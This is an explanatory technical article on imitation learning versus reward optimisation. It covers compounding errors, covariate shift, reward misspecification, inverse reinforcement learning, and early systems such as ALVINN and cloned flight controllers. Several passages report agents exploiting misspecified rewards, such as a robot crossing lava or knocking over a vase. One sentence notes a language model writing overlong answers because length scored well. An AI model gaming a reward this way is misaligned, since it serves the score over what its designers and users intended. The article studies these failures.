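# Imitating demonstrations or optimising a reward: compounding errors and behaviour in states the demonstrations never covered

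## Two ways to specify behaviour: showing actions or scoring outcomes

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two main ways of telling an artificial agent what to do. In imitation learning, an expert (a person or another program) performs the task, and a learning program trains the agent to copy the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a rule that scores what happens, and the learning program adjusts the agent until its total score is high. Language model developers commonly use both, one after the other.

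The two approaches differ most in situations that nobody considered when specifying the task. Demonstrations cover only the situations that came up during recording. A reward function gives a score in every situation, but its designer chose the scores with only some situations in mind.

### States, policies and rewards

Researchers describe both approaches with the same model, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one run.

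A policy π gives an action, or a probability π(a|s) for each action, in every state. Game theorists call this a strategy and define it as a complete contingent plan, which specifies a move for every situation that could arise, even those the player never expects to reach. A neural network is always a complete plan in this sense because it produces an output for any input, even if nothing in its training was relevant to that input.

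A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. The expected total reward of a policy is

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ],

where E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest J. Many versions also multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

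Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, turns the recording into N pairs of a state and the expert's action there, and treats them as an ordinary prediction problem. It minimises

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

which reaches zero when the policy gives probability 1 to every recorded action. (For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the squared distance to the expert's action often takes the place of the logarithm.) The sum runs over the recorded pairs and nothing else. What the policy does in any other state has no effect on the loss.

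A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy acts. An agent that learns from demonstrations trains on the expert's state distribution, but once it acts, its own policy determines which states occur. Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it encounters when it acts. A change in the environment can cause it, and so can a single mistake that takes the agent to a state the expert never visited.

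### A corridor and a crate

A delivery robot on this map illustrates both kinds of specification. It moves up, down, left or right, starting in B1 and finishing in B5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | wet concrete | wet concrete | wet concrete | floor |
| **B** | start | corridor | corridor | corridor | goal |
| **C** | floor | wall | wall | wall | floor |
| **D** | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

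The state consists of the robot's cell and whether a crate stands in B3. The robot must choose an action in 31 states, 16 without the crate and 15 with it. The expert demonstrates the task many times, always with the corridor clear and always by moving right four times, so the recordings cover only four states no matter how many runs are saved. They leave the action unspecified in the other 27 states, so about 18 quadrillion (4²⁷) different deterministic policies reproduce the demonstrations with a cloning loss of zero.

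Now somebody leaves a crate in B3. Every state the cloned robot meets is new to it. A typical network treats similar inputs alike, and the most similar recorded states are all labelled "right", so the robot probably rolls up to the crate and pushes. It might instead turn round or wander. The training data don't determine which it does, so the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates.

Suppose the designer had written a reward instead: −1 for every decision and +10 for reaching the goal. With the corridor clear, the best route takes four moves and earns 6. With the crate in place, a planner or a retrained agent compares the remaining routes and chooses row A, which takes six moves and earns 4, over row D, which takes eight and earns 2. The cloned robot would earn −20 if it pushed the crate for a horizon of 20 decisions. Cases like this motivate the claim that a reward carries over to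 new surroundings better than a policy does. However, the route through row A crosses three cells of wet concrete. The designer would have penalised entering them heavily, but didn't consider it because the robot had no reason to enter row A when the corridor was clear.

The demonstrations did not show what to do in some states, and the reward contained a wrong value. The cloned robot chose the missing actions by generalising from nearby states, and those actions could have been good or bad. The reward-driven robot chose its actions by searching for a high total reward, which steers it away from cells that the designer scored too low and towards cells that the designer scored too high.

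*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) simulates this failure in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward that works well on a training map of grass, dirt and targets, but the test map also contains lava. A robot that optimises the reward as written drives through the lava. In the harder variants, the designer builds no lava detector, so the score for lava comes from detectors made for other terrain and is close to arbitrary. A reward computed from learned features therefore extrapolates to unfamiliar states much as a cloned policy does, except that the errors start in the scores rather than in the choice of actions.

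To fix this, they treated the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the map the designer had in mind. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the agent should consider both plausible. Their agent computed a probability distribution over possible intended rewards, planned cautiously where those rewards disagreed, and avoided the lava. The method requires someone to supply the set of candidate rewards and an accurate description of the training map.

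### The incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that a reward function is like an incomplete contract and has gaps for much the same reasons. A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and economists and legal scholars have long held that people can almost never write one. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, for example, leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward designers likewise cannot think of every contingency, and thinking of more takes time and money. Some things they care about, such as a self-driving car's courtesy to other drivers, are hard to score. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to revise the reward once they know more. On this view,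 misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and better drafting will reduce it but not eliminate it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid per box would walk round the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases either. She would read an implied term into the contract, because she would face consequences from courts, employers, neighbours and her own conscience if she broke the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for machines will also need to draw on norms outside the reward. They think a general rule such as "change as little as possible" would not be enough, because the vase may not matter if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

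The argument applies to demonstrations too. A new porter who watched a colleague walk down the corridor would infer the purpose of the walk and some limits on how to achieve it, though neither is in the recording, so she would not spend the afternoon pushing a crate.

The analogy is limited because a human worker has interests of her own that the contract must work around, whereas a machine gets its objective from the designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this, but reply that any gap between the written reward and the intended one recreates a conflict of interest in practice. Their paper also contains no procedure for supplying implied terms. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which builds on the contract literature, calls it "mostly a conceptual framework", which seems fair. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues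 (2025) apply the argument to language models, whose developers usually train the reward function on human comparisons between answers. Such a reward reflects people's values in the scenarios the annotators saw, and one result is a model that writes long answers because length scored well. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote that paper, so it extends the original argument more than it corroborates it.

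### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the missing values from the expert's behaviour by inferring a reward function from demonstrations. The corridor example shows that different rewards can fit the same demonstrations yet lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Let c be an extra reward, positive or negative, for each entry into a cell of wet concrete. With the corridor clear, the best route over the concrete earns 4 + 3c, against 6 for the corridor. The expert's route is therefore the best one for every c below ⅔, so the demonstrations fit a small bonus for concrete as well as they fit a penalty of a million. Once the crate arrives, the row D route earns 2, so the robot crosses the concrete if c is above −⅔ and takes row D if c is below it.

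Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert leave the reward essentially free in the states the expert never visits, except that it can't make a detour through them attractive. In the corridor, this means c must stay below ⅔. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent uses the inferred reward in an environment where actions have different effects, as in the corridor once "right" no longer leads from B2 to B3. Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward can fit the training environment and still take any average value wherever an action's effects have changed. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the state the action leads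 to, and it doesn't establish which of the rewards permitted by the data a given algorithm would choose.

More varied demonstrations narrow the range. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner watch the same agent in several environments of its choosing and recovered the reward as fully as theory allows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, assuming the expert acts with a particular kind of randomness. In the corridor, a single demonstration of the expert going round the crate through row D would rule out every c above −⅔ and fill in eight of the cloned policy's blank entries, but someone would have to think of the crate before recording it.

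### What a reward can and cannot express

Some wishes might be impossible to write down as a reward, even for a designer who foresaw everything. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this hypothesis. They asked whether a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action (and possibly the next state) but not on earlier history, can make a chosen set of acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse.

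For some combinations of environment and task, no reward can specify the task correctly. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the robot must use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies satisfy this. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that use the same action twice are also optimal, even though they fail the task. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

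A third example concerns contingency plans. A policy can specify an action for a state that the agent will never reach, but no reward can enforce that choice because it never affects the total. However, a policy gives only the right action and doesn't rank the wrong ones. The cloning loss assigns the same loss to a missed prediction whether the robot then stands still or drives into a fire, while a reward can penalise driving into the fire far more heavily.

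Some of these limits disappear if the reward may depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office robot that earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks in a set order, so the reward must track what the robot has already done. However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which Sutton's claim holds. According to Abel and Ho's summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference obeys the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth, which governs how a step of delay changes the weight of an outcome. A designer who rejects any added risk of injury, however large the gain in speed, violates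 continuity, one of the four standard axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that preferences of this type can require a reward with two components, in which the second only breaks ties in the first.

Abel and colleagues' most relevant theorem for the crate in the corridor is that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of a set of environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. For such a task, a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may have no correct reward to write.

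## 1988 to 2004: copied drivers and pilots, and the first arguments for learning a reward

The first systems trained to copy people steered vehicles, because skilled people find it far easier to drive or fly than to explain how they do it. The builders soon found that good demonstrations leave out the states in which the copy fails. Some computed the missing actions for those states. Others began to learn goals or rewards from the demonstrations instead.

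### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau described the 1988 version in *ALVINN*. It had 1,217 inputs: a 30 × 32 camera image, an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one input for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units. Of the 46 outputs, 45 stood for steering curvatures from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the one with the highest activation.

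Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 simulated road images instead of human driving. Each image was labelled with the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train on a human driver next, and warned that the training would have to include recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

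By 1991 Pomerleau was training the network while a person drove. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* calls this training "on-the-fly". The network trained on the current camera image, paired with the direction in which the person was steering. It now took only the camera image as input, and had 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs. The target activation peaked at the driver's direction and fell off as exp(−d²/10) at a distance of d output units, so that slightly different roads called for only slightly different outputs.

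A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back from it. Yet a network's small errors will eventually take the van there. Pomerleau considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. Somebody would then have had to switch the training off during each swerve outwards and on again during the return, or the network would have learned to swerve outwards as well as to steer back. The driver would also have had to swerve on many kinds of road, which is slow, and dangerous in traffic.

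Pomerleau instead used a program to generate the missing views, making 14 altered copies of every camera image that showed the road as it would look from other viewpoints. The first version only simulated sideways shifts of the van. The later version, described in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, simulated random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees. The camera's height and angle were known and the program treated the ground as flat, so it could calculate each pixel's new position using perspective geometry.

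Each copy also needed a steering label, which the driver had not supplied. The program assumed that the driver's current arc, of radius r_p, led to a target point in the centre of the road at a distance l ahead, where l was the distance the van would cover in two to three seconds. A van going straight on from the original position would miss that point by

d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²).

From a position shifted by s and rotated by θ, the miss becomes

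d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l tan θ),

and the arc that leads back to the target has radius

r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

Suppose the driver is going straight, so d_p is zero, and l is 20 metres. A copy shifted 0.6 metres to the right gets the label "turn left on a radius of 334 metres". If the copy also points 6 degrees to the right, the radius falls to 76 metres.

The altered images had to be realistic, because the network would use any cue that predicted the steering. A shifted view includes a strip of ground outside the camera's original view, and an early version of the program filled it by smearing the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by it and drove poorly on real roads, where the images had no smear. Filling the strip by extending the markings along the direction of the road reduced the steering error on 100 test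 images by 37%.

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of a cycle path at 4 miles per hour, after training them on another stretch that ended in a long right turn. The network trained only on the camera's original images drove off the right-hand side. One that also trained on the altered copies completed the stretch, on average 29 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 63 centimetres. Adding a buffer of 200 varied examples, so that recent images could not crowd out older ones, reduced these figures to 2.7 and 14.8 centimetres. The comparison is stronger evidence for the combined method than for the recovery argument alone, because Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the final right turn, and the altered copies add variety as well as recoveries.

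With both remedies, about four minutes of human driving was enough to train a network for one kind of road. ALVINN networks eventually drove up to 22 miles without intervention and reached 55 miles per hour, compared with half a mile and 20 miles per hour in 1991.

ALVINN's recovery behaviour came from a geometric model and an assumed goal, the point in the centre of the road, although the system is usually remembered as pure imitation. The remedy worked because a lateral shift is easy to foresee and the right response is easy to calculate, but it didn't help in other unfamiliar states. One network drove well along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, but swerved from side to side in the other direction, with the ditch on the left. Pomerleau examined its hidden units and found that it steered mostly by the ditch.

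### Cloned pilots

Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie applied the same idea to a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly* (1992). Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, recount the experiment and its troubles. Each pilot followed a fixed plan in seven stages:

1. take off and climb to 2,000 feet;
2. level out and fly to 32,000 feet from the start;
3. turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees;
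4. at a north–south distance of 42,000 feet, turn left towards the runway;
5. line up with the runway;
6. descend;
7. land.

Three people flew the flight plan 30 times each, which gave about 90,000 recorded control actions. The simulator paired each action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier, because a person takes at least a second to respond. A program called C4.5 used these pairs to build a decision tree for each of four controls (elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps) in each stage of the flight. The experimenters kept each pilot's data separate because one person may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, and a mixture of the two would match neither pilot's way of flying.

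Some of the resulting rules were very short. During take-off, one pilot's elevator tree pulled the stick back hard once the plane was moving and returned it to level when the nose rose past 4 degrees. The built-in delay then carried the nose to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached. The clones could complete the flight, and they flew smoothly because C4.5 pruned branches that only reproduced a pilot's lapses of attention.

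However, Bain and Sammut write that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of its training data, and that noise during training helped only to some extent. They attribute this to the rules, which connect situations to actions without representing what the actions are for. The take-off rule does not mention the goal of reaching 2,000 feet, so the clone would keep pulling the stick even if the elevators stopped working.

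One response was to plan for the failures in advance. In CHURPS, a method Stirling developed in 1995, an expert rates how strongly each control influences each goal. A program then works out a plan for every combination of small and large deviations from the goals, and for every combination of broken controls, and C4.5 compresses the plans into rules. The controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones, but they required much more work from the expert, who had to restate a simple left turn as target values and tolerances for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb.

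Bain and Sammut's system, GRAIL, learned both parts from recorded flights. Its effects rules predict what a control does, for example how fast the nose rises at a given elevator setting. Its goals rules give a target for the current situation, such as holding the nose 10 degrees up for most of the climb. At every step the controller looks up the target and picks the control setting whose predicted effect is closest to it. For take-off, GRAIL's controller had 65 lines of code learned from one flight, while the ordinary clone had 221 lines learned from 30 flights. For the approach to landing, GRAIL's had 680 lines and the clone's had 8,542.

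GRAIL had not yet landed the plane, though. Bain and Sammut hoped it would be more robust but had still to test this. Its goal rules were also cloned from demonstrations. They set the target from the plane's height and distance from the runway, so a flight plan with different targets at the same positions would need new rules. Two years later, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut took the goal-directed approach further and reused the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new ones.

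### Swinging up a pendulum

The flight experiments separated goals from effects inside a cloned controller, whereas Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, used an explicit reward. Their robot arm had to swing up a pendulum hanging below its hand and balance it above the hand. First, a person demonstrated the task while a vision system tracked quantities the experimenters had chosen, including the pendulum's angle, according to Davies's (2000) summary of the paper.

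Copying the person's movement was not enough for the robot to do the pendulum task. Atkeson and Schaal then had the robot learn a reward function and a model of how the pendulum responds, and a planner computed a policy from the two. With the planner, the robot learned the task quickly. They also added a component that corrected the behaviour directly from the results of each attempt, without using the model. This helped because some of the model's errors came from its structure, so more data would not have removed them.

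This is early evidence for optimising a reward rather than copying, but the copying was crude. A replayed hand movement doesn't respond to the pendulum, so if the pendulum falls slightly behind, every later push comes at the wrong moment. A cloned policy would at least react to the pendulum's angle. The experiment shows that a recorded movement is a poor substitute for a policy, but it doesn't show how behavioural cloning would have done on the same arm.

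A companion study, Schaal (1997), supports the emphasis on models. It compared ways of using a demonstration to speed up reinforcement learning. On nonlinear tasks, such as the swing-up, only the methods that learned a model gained much from the demonstration. Every method gained on tasks where the system responds almost in proportion to the control. In one such task, the robot arm used a model and learned to balance a pole in a single trial after a 30-second demonstration.

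### The reward as the definition of the task

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly to explain the behaviour of people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Ng and Russell (2000) treated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also argued that a reward defines a task better than a policy does, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

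The corridor robot shows the appeal of learning a reward. Its policy had to specify an action in 31 states, while its reward consisted of two numbers. If the floor became slippery and moves sometimes failed, the best action in many states might change, but the reward would stay the same.

Ng and Russell also proved how little the behaviour says about the reward, even in the best case, where the observer knows the expert's action in every state and exactly how the world responds. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and P_a the same table when the agent takes action a everywhere. The value V of a state is the expected discounted reward from there on, which satisfies

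V = R + γP*V, and therefore V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it leads to better states on average, which means that (P* − P_a)V is at least zero in every state for every action a. Substituting for V gives

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a.

The expert's policy is optimal under any R that satisfies these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum.

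Among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and among those, small and simple ones. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a reward efficiently. These preferences are a reasonable guess about what rewards tend to look like, but they add no evidence about this particular expert. When the demonstrations fit two rewards equally well, the agent's behaviour in a new environment therefore depends on that guess.

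### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to avoid the ambiguity when an agent only has to match the expert in the same environment, since it then does not need the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might be its lane and its distance from the next car.

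Let μ(π) be the vector of expected discounted feature totals under policy π. The policy's expected discounted total reward is then w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights. If the learner's feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, their expected total rewards differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward function without identifying that function.

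The algorithm searches for such a policy by repeatedly looking for a reward that would expose the difference:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

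When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε². The guarantee depends on the features. If the expert cares about something that is not on the list, the learner can match every listed total and still do badly. (Adversarial imitation later replaced the fixed list with a trained network.)

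They tested the method on a simulated three-lane motorway, where the learner's car moved faster than the rest of the traffic and could change lanes or drive along either verge. From about two minutes of demonstration per driving style, the method learned policies that visibly resembled the demonstrations. The styles included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the evidence that the method worked was that the driving looked similar and the feature totals were close to those of the demonstrations.

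The method dealt with ALVINN's recovery problem without altering images. Reinforcement learning ran the learner's own policies in the simulator, where they could stray into states the demonstrator had avoided, and the inferred reward scored those states too. The learner could therefore learn to steer a car back from the verge, provided the reward weights favoured the road.

### What the transfer claim assumes

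A reward does not specify which actions will earn it, so an agent that takes a learned reward into new surroundings needs a planner, or further training, to choose its actions. It also needs either a model of how those surroundings respond or a safe way to experiment in them. A policy can produce an action without any of these, though the action may be wrong.

A good model of the dynamics is hard to get. Ng and Russell's inequalities include the transition probabilities P_a for actions the expert never took, so recordings of the expert cannot supply all of them. Atkeson found that planners that followed a learned model exactly often failed to find a reasonable plan early in learning, and that planners allowed to deviate from it often did better. Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty by training and testing in the same simulator. Their driving experiment is good evidence that a learner can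 match an expert by learning a reward, but it did not test whether the reward transfers.

Bain and Sammut's line counts offer some support for "succinct", though GRAIL flew less well than the clone it was compared with. Isaac and Sammut reused learned manoeuvres on a new flight path, which supports "transferable". But both systems copied their goals from pilots and used no reward function, so the benefit seems to come from separating the goal from the means of reaching it, and a reward is one way to do that.

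The reward must also be right in the new states, and ALVINN's dirt road shows how it could go wrong. Suppose an apprenticeship learner had two features, "between the edges of the road" and "ditch close by on the right", and both were present throughout the demonstration. Their totals would be equal, so the demonstration would not determine how to divide the weight between them. With all the weight on the road edges, the reward would work unchanged in the opposite direction, and a planner could drive back without further training. This is the case Ng and Russell had in mind. With all the weight on the ditch, a planner on the return journey would try to cross the ditch to get it onto its right. The cloned network only swerved, and its weak road detectors kept the van on the road. A single demonstration driven the other way would have ruled out the ditch reward, and would probably have steadied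 the cloned network as well.

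## 2006 to 2010: the proof that copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length

Pomerleau had a remedy for ALVINN's small steering errors by 1991, but the first proofs of how badly such errors can compound came later. Matti Kääriäinen gave one in 2006 for programs that label a sequence one item at a time. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general limit for imitation. A learner that errs at a rate ε on states the expert visits can do worse than the expert by up to εT² over T decisions.

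### The derivation

Ross and Bagnell counted costs instead of rewards. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over T steps. The performance gap is C(π) − C(π*), where π* is the expert's policy. They assumed the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

Let εₜ be the chance that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the task's T steps. A developer can estimate ε by testing the learner on demonstrations held out from training.

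1. Let the expert perform the task, and note in each state what the learner would have done. The chance that the two have disagreed at least once by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.
2. Until the first disagreement, a learner acting alone visits the same states as the expert and pays the same costs. The chance that it has left the expert's path by step t is therefore also at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
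3. Once off the path, the learner pays at most 1 more per step than the expert. Its expected extra cost at step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
4. Now add up the steps. The term ε₁ appears T times, ε₂ appears T − 1 times, and ε_T appears once. Counting every term T times gives an upper limit of T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals εT².

The result is

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + εT².

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) writes out the original proof, which reaches the same result by tracking the probability that the learner has made no mistake so far. If the error rate is the same at every step, the exact sum is εT(T + 1)/2, so the rounding up in step 4 roughly doubles the answer.

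In ordinary supervised prediction, the total number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. A program that labels photographs with a 1% error rate averages one mistake per hundred photographs, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. When a program steers a car, a wrong turn of the wheel changes the next camera image, so one mistake can lead to others.

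*An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with a steering policy trained to copy a person playing a racing game. The policy's errors on held-out data were close to its errors on the training data, so it had not just memorised its examples. It still failed three or four times a lap, and it kept failing several times a lap however much data it trained on.

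### Two tasks that reach the limit

An upper limit may be far too pessimistic, so Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the learner's cost really does grow with T². According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the learner's expected cost in that example is

(1 − εT) C(π*) + εT².

A learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step can lose εT² more than the expert. Suppose it chooses wrongly there with probability εT and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, so that its error rate averaged over T steps is ε. If the wrong first choice leads somewhere that loses it 1 point at every step, the learner loses T points with probability εT, and otherwise loses what the expert loses. When the expert loses nothing, the average gap is exactly εT². For T = 10 and ε = 0.01, the learner goes wrong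 in one run out of ten and loses 10 points in that run, an average loss of 1 point per run.

Kääriäinen's lower bound concerns sequences of binary labels in which each label depends on the one before. A classifier that trained with the correct previous label as an input must use its own previous output when it runs alone. Kääriäinen showed that for some such tasks an error rate of ε in training leads to an expected number of wrong labels equal to

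T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

This formula comes from a simple task in which every label in the sequence equals the one before it. The classifier only has to repeat its input, but it flips the label by mistake with probability ε. During training it always receives the correct previous label, so a flip makes only one label wrong. When it runs on its own outputs, the labels after a flip are also wrong, until a second flip restores the correct label. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.52 wrong labels in a sequence of 10 and 28.7 in a sequence of 100.

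*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) summarises the formula as roughly T/2 "for small ε or large T", which is right for large T but not for small ε. In a very long sequence, the classifier is wrong about half the time. But if T stays fixed and ε shrinks, the number of wrong labels is about εT²/2, which falls towards zero and agrees with the order of growth that Ross and colleagues give.

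### A mistake that cannot be undone

In both examples one mistake can spoil many later steps. Take a car that drives perfectly except that at each step it has a 1% chance of going into a ditch. It cannot get out again, and that step and every later one cost 1. The chance that the car is in the ditch at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so the expected total cost is

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε.

The table compares this car with one that also errs 1% of the time but corrects each mistake at once, so it affects only one step.

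| Decisions (T) | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected cost, mistake irreversible | Expected cost, mistakes undone at once | Upper limit εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.97 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 114.3 | 2 | 400 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 1,901 | 20 | 40,000 |

Doubling the journey from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the expected cost by 3.7 when mistakes are irreversible, close to the 4 that quadratic growth would give. From 100 to 200 steps the factor is 3.1, and from 1,000 to 2,000 it is 2.1. The factor falls because no step can cost more than 1. Early in the journey, the chance of being in the ditch rises by about one percentage point per step, so each step adds a little more to the expected cost than the last. After several hundred steps the car is almost certainly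 in the ditch, and each further step adds almost 1. The car takes 99 good steps on average before its first mistake, so the expected cost of a long journey of T steps is close to T − 99.

The square law therefore describes tasks that are short compared with 1/ε, the average number of steps until a mistake. For tasks longer than that, the bound εT² exceeds T, the largest total penalty any policy can receive, so it is uninformative.

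For short tasks, the law means that the error rate must fall sharply as the task gets longer if the expected cost is to stay the same. To drive 100 steps at an expected cost of 0.53, which was the cost of 10 steps before, the car would need an error rate nearly a hundred times lower. The car that undoes its mistakes would need an error rate only ten times lower to keep its own expected cost the same over a journey ten times longer.

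### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies, both of which let the learner influence the states in which the expert demonstrates. The simpler one, forward training, learns a separate policy for each step of the task:

1. Record what the expert does in the starting states, and train the first policy on those recordings.
2. Run the first policy for one step, then hand control to the expert. Record what the expert does in the states that this produces, and train the second policy on them.
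3. Run the first two policies for one step each, hand over again, and continue in this way until every step has its policy.

Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will encounter later, including states reached through earlier policies' mistakes. If the first policy tends to drift left, the second sees the expert steering back from the left. Pomerleau needed a geometric model to generate such examples for ALVINN, but here the learner reaches these states through its own mistakes and the expert shows how to act in them.

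The number of wrong actions then grows as εT, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states. This rate may be harder to keep low than the error rate on the expert's states. The total cost also grows in proportion to T if the expert can recover from any single mistake at little extra cost, a property known as recoverability. Forward training would not help the car in the ditch, because the expert has no way out to demonstrate.

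Forward training needs a separate policy for each time step, so ten minutes of driving at ten decisions a second would take 6,000 policies. Each policy needs new demonstrations, which can't be collected until the previous policy is ready. A developer can't stop halfway, because the later steps would have no policy, and a task without a fixed length leaves the number of policies undefined. Ross and colleagues concluded that forward training is unusable in most real applications.

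### SMILe

The second remedy, Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning (SMILe), produces a single policy that works at every step. It starts with the expert in full control and gradually hands over to trained policies. In each round, the current mixture of expert and trained policies performs the task, the expert labels the states it visits with the right action, and a new policy trains on those labels. The new policy then takes over part of the expert's share. After n rounds the mixture is

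πₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ π* + α [π̂₁ + (1 − α) π̂₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ π̂ₙ],

where π̂ⱼ is the policy trained in round j and α is a small number. The weights are probabilities, and the mixture draws a policy afresh at every step. With α = 0.1, the expert makes 90% of the decisions after the first round, 81% after the second and just under 10% after 22 rounds. At the end the developer removes the expert and scales up the remaining weights to add to 1.

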